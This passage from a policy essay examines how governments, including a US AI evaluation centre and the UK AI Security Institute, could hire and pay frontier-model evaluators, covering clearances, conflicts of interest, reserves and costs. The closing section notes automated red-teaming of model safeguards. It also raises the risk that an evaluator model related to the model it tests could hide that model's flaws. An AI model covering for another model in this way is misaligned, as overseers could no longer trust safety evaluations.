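Some of those people drop out because hiring takes so long. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), found that even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months. Hiring at the EU AI Office also takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

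Security clearance adds to the delay. LawAI reports that a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and that clearance for the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to more than a year. A new evaluator could therefore spend much of a two-year appointment unable to see the classified results that make government testing valuable. Only US citizens can get these clearances, which excludes many AI experts who live in America. Past drug use can disqualify others or discourage them from applying.

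Company shares are a more expensive problem. A federal official generally can't work on a matter that affects a company in which they own shares, so a model evaluator with a stake in Anthropic would usually have to sell it. An engineer who owns $2 million of Anthropic shares, and expects another $1.5 million over the next two years if they stay, would probably have to sell the shares they own, give up the rest and take a lower salary to join CAISSI. The rules have a good purpose, because an official with that much money in Anthropic would profit from being lenient, but they are hardest on the people with the most recent experience.

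Nationality is the main restriction in Brussels. Everyone at the EU AI Office must be an EU citizen, and Transformer also found informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said there were very few European AI experts, and that many moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

American recruits also have reason to worry about job security. About a quarter of the government's AI-specific job listings dated from 2024 or later, according to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*. Many of these hires were still on probation, and so much easier to fire, when the Trump administration began mass dismissals in February 2025. The federal workforce shrank by about 250,000 through dismissals and resignations. Trump has since formally proposed a pay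 freeze for most federal workers, though he told Congress it wouldn't hurt recruitment, according to Government Executive's *White House* news page.

Good researchers also want enough computing power to do interesting work. If one round of a demanding hacking test costs $500,000, as in the earlier example, twenty rounds would use up CAISSI's entire annual budget. The America First Policy Institute says the government is also short of computers secure enough for classified work, so even an agency with money might have to wait for access.

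### What UK AISI offers instead of money

UK AISI is a useful test of whether other attractions can make up for lower pay. It recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and at least two people left the EU AI Office to join it in 2025. In its red-team advertisement, the institute promises early access to frontier models, plenty of computing power, chances to publish, and "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told Transformer that its founders had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy.

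The institute's hiring rules vary by job. The red-team post needs only a criminal record check and basic vetting before appointment, although the institute strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorism check. The institute may accept applicants of any nationality for this post. A 2025 post listed in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist* required full security clearance, for which candidates normally need two years' residence in Britain. Varying the rules seems more sensible than applying the strictest one to everyone, because plenty of safety research involves no state secrets.

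But UK AISI also pays much better than other British public employers. At its highest advertised level, a "technical allowance" of £70,395 nearly doubles the civil service base salary of £74,605. The lowest level starts at £65,000, while the Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered £45,505 to £51,241 for a research engineer in August. So a sense of mission alone didn't attract these people.

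The allowances cost little for what they achieve. An average allowance of £50,000 for 100 technical staff would cost £5 million a year, about 8% of the institute's roughly £60 million budget.

UK AISI changed pay, vetting, nationality rules and working conditions together, so it is unclear which mattered most to its success. Its staff numbers also don't measure how many people turned down offers or how soon recruits leave. Maximum pay was still £145,000 in 2025, so inflation is reducing its value. Still, the institute's experience suggests that a government doesn't need to match frontier developers' pay if it offers a comfortable salary, good access to models and work that people find important.

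### Raising pay and hiring faster

The simplest American remedy is critical position pay, which lets OPM approve higher salaries for jobs that need exceptional expertise. The America First Policy Institute suggests using it for some AI roles. Agencies have rarely used this authority, which the law limits to 800 posts across the government, and salaries above $253,100 need the president's written approval. It could help CAISI hire a chief scientist and several senior researchers, but hiring a full team at such salaries would need unusual support from the White House.

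The institute also wants Congress to let each agency hire up to 20 "Highly Qualified AI Experts" outside the normal pay range and hiring rules. The Pentagon already has a similar power. Twenty people would make a big difference to a body as small as CAISSI, so this may be the most practical of the pay proposals.

Direct hiring lets an agency skip most of the steps for ranking and comparing applicants. OPM has authorised it for technical AI jobs until 2028, and agencies often use it. But the America First Policy Institute points out that selecting candidates was never the hardest part of hiring. A faster process helps agencies hire people who already want the job, but it doesn't lead more researchers to consider applying.

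The US Tech Force is meant to attract more applicants. OPM announced it in December 2025 as a programme that places 1,000 fellows at a time in federal agencies for one or two years, under managers from the private sector. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. That is encouraging, but expressing interest takes much less commitment than accepting a job. Most government technology work also needs ordinary software engineers rather than people who can evaluate frontier models.

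Agencies pay the fellows' salaries, which is difficult for small agencies. The America First Policy Institute proposes that Congress contribute $50 million to cover a third of each fellow's pay. For 1,000 fellows, that is $50,000 each, which implies an average salary of about $150,000, well below the federal limit. The programme may therefore attract promising people early in their careers but is unlikely to attract many senior researchers from frontier developers.

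### Borrowing experts

A part-time reserve would let specialists keep their private jobs. Existing law allows "special government employees" to serve for up to 130 days a year, so a small pilot would not need new legislation. The America First Policy Institute proposes starting at the Pentagon, with $100 million from Congress for pay and clearances. LawAI wants a national reserve of people who already have clearances, train together and can return to their jobs afterwards, as military reservists can.

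Pay would matter less in a reserve, because most members would have another income, but the government's rates are still low. CAISSI's parent agency can pay outside experts up to $629.84 a day, or about $82,000 for 130 days, according to NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026). The closest precedent is an Army Reserve unit formed in June 2025, in which four technology executives, including one from Meta and one from OpenAI, became part-time lieutenant colonels. They advise on military technology but don't judge whether their employers' models are safe.

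Secondments are longer loans of staff from one organisation to another. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a federal agency can borrow someone from a university, a nonprofit or a federally funded research centre and share the cost with their employer. The law excludes for-profit companies, which employ most of the relevant experts. A separate Pentagon scheme, created by Congress in a 2017 defence act, allows exchanges with companies, and Congress could extend it to CAISSI. Meanwhile, CAISSI could borrow people from nonprofit evaluators, although they are short of staff too.

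For emergencies, LawAI recommends surge teams, groups of outside experts whom the government could call in within days. An agency could pay contractors a retainer so that they could start work as soon as something like the Hugging Face break-in happened. Contracts and clearances take months, so the agency would need to arrange them beforehand. LawAI also warns that companies may refuse to lend their experts in a crisis, because they would need them to deal with it themselves.

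Surge teams work well for investigations, which have a clear start and finish. They work less well for routine oversight, because an agency without permanent experts may not recognise an emergency or know which outsiders to call.

### Agencies with their own pay scales

American bank regulators avoid much of the pay problem. In 1989, after hundreds of savings banks had failed, Congress let the main federal bank regulators set salaries outside the General Schedule. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, covers its costs mainly through fees on those banks, so it doesn't depend on a yearly vote in Congress. It therefore already has two of the advantages Thomas wants for an industry body.

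An AI agency could copy this if Congress passed a law. A levy that raised $60 million a year from the six signatories of the Joint Commitment would cost each $10 million if split equally. Anthropic's personnel costs were about $18 million a day in the third quarter. The levy would have to be compulsory, or a company unhappy with the agency's findings could stop paying.

Higher pay can attract people who understand a risk, but it doesn't guarantee better oversight, because their managers still have to let them act on it. The Federal Reserve funds itself and sets its own salaries. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision of the bank and found that supervisors hadn't fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was, and hadn't done enough to make it fix the problems they did find.

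### The revolving door

Easier movement between government and industry brings expertise into government, but it can also bias officials, even honest ones who have made no deal with a company. Someone on loan from OpenAI knows they will return there, and a civil servant who hopes to earn several times as much at Anthropic may hesitate to write a damning report about the company.

OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, the former Army secretary, two months after he resigned. *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Gwanhoo Lee of American University thinks the move could raise concerns about conflicts of interest. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, has counted more than 100 senior Biden administration officials who went on to companies in the AI industry. But it defines the industry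 broadly enough to include Amazon, and it acknowledges that the Trump administration may have pushed some of these people out of government. Such moves are common, but the count doesn't measure whether they changed any official's decisions.

Some evidence also suggests that government work doesn't usually lead people into new careers. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (2026) studied 27 former federal chief AI officers and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. Those officers mainly oversaw how agencies used AI, so the finding may not apply to people who test frontier models, whose skills developers want much more.

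Secondments from developers also create conflicts of interest. An OpenAI employee on loan to CAISI shouldn't judge OpenAI's models, and Anthropic would reasonably object to a competitor's employee seeing its unreleased models and internal documents. That leaves work such as developing general test methods or evaluating open-weight models, which is useful but doesn't fill the most important gap. People from universities and nonprofits are easier to place.

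Long bans on joining industry would discourage people from taking permanent government jobs. At the median pay for software engineers, a two-year ban could cost someone more than $1 million in lost earnings. The rule for bank regulators is narrower. For one year after leaving the government, a senior examiner can't work for a bank they recently supervised. Under a similar rule for AI, someone who had led the evaluation of an Anthropic model could still go straight to Google.

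This rule is harsher when there are few developers. An evaluator who had led tests of all six signatories' models couldn't join any of those companies for a year. An agency could limit this by assigning each evaluator to only one or two companies, and it could change the assignments every few years so that nobody became too friendly with a company. It could also pay departing staff for part of the waiting period, which would be expensive per person but affordable for a small team.

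### What a hundred specialists would cost

A hundred specialists would cost $25 million a year in pay at $250,000 each, or $60 million at $600,000 each. An agency could in principle pay $250,000 under existing law, since that is just under the current federal ceiling with bonuses. Paying $600,000, which is a little above the median for software engineers at AI companies, would almost certainly need new legislation.

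For comparison, Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans capital spending of up to $205 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and equipment, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026).

| | 100 specialists at $250,000 | 100 specialists at $600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly pay | $25 million | $60 million |
| Compared with the $10 million budget that ABC News reports for CAISSI | 2.5 times | 6 times |
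| Compared with the nearly $100 million Obernolte thinks the centre needs | About a quarter | About 60% |
| Time Alphabet takes to spend as much on capital projects | Just over an hour | About two and a half hours |

Benefits, offices, security and computing power would add to the cost. Employing 300 people at Anthropic's average personnel cost, including shares, would come to about $385 million a year, which is a lot for one office but very little for the federal government. LawAI therefore seems too pessimistic when it says that employing hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would be "prohibitively expensive" for federal budgets. Its claim that the pay limits probably make such hiring impossible is more convincing. Congress could change those limits, though politicians may find it hard to defend paying a civil servant more than the president's $400,000 salary.

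An agency also doesn't need to pay everyone $600,000. The $35 million difference between the two budgets would pay for 70 rounds of the $500,000 hacking test, or for another 140 people at $250,000. UK AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff on salaries of up to about $193,000, although salaries are generally lower in London than in San Francisco. A mixed team seems the best value. Paying 85 people $250,000 and 15 people $600,000 would cost about $30 million and let the agency compete for the few experts who are hardest to replace.

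### Whether AI tools could do the work

AI tools can already do part of an evaluator's job. UK AISI's red team uses language models to attack other models' safeguards automatically, and AI agents can write test software and search long records of a model's behaviour. A small agency could use them to run far more tests than its staff could by hand.

The saving in people is smaller, because somebody still has to decide what to test and whether to believe the result. Suppose a review takes 100 working days, 70 for building and running tests and 30 for judgement. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the review takes 37 days, and the same team can do about 2.7 times as many. Even if the tests took no time, the team could do only 3.3 times as many. Similarly, Anthropic's staff reported a much larger speed-up in their own work than METR found in the company's overall progress.

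Developers use the same tools, so evaluators will also have more to check. If new models arrive twice as often and each needs tests for more kinds of danger, the extra work could easily cancel out the saving. An agency would also have to choose carefully which AI it used, because a model closely related to the one being tested may share its blind spots or, in the worst case, hide its flaws. Using a competitor's model would reduce that risk, but the agency would need its own experts to check that model too.
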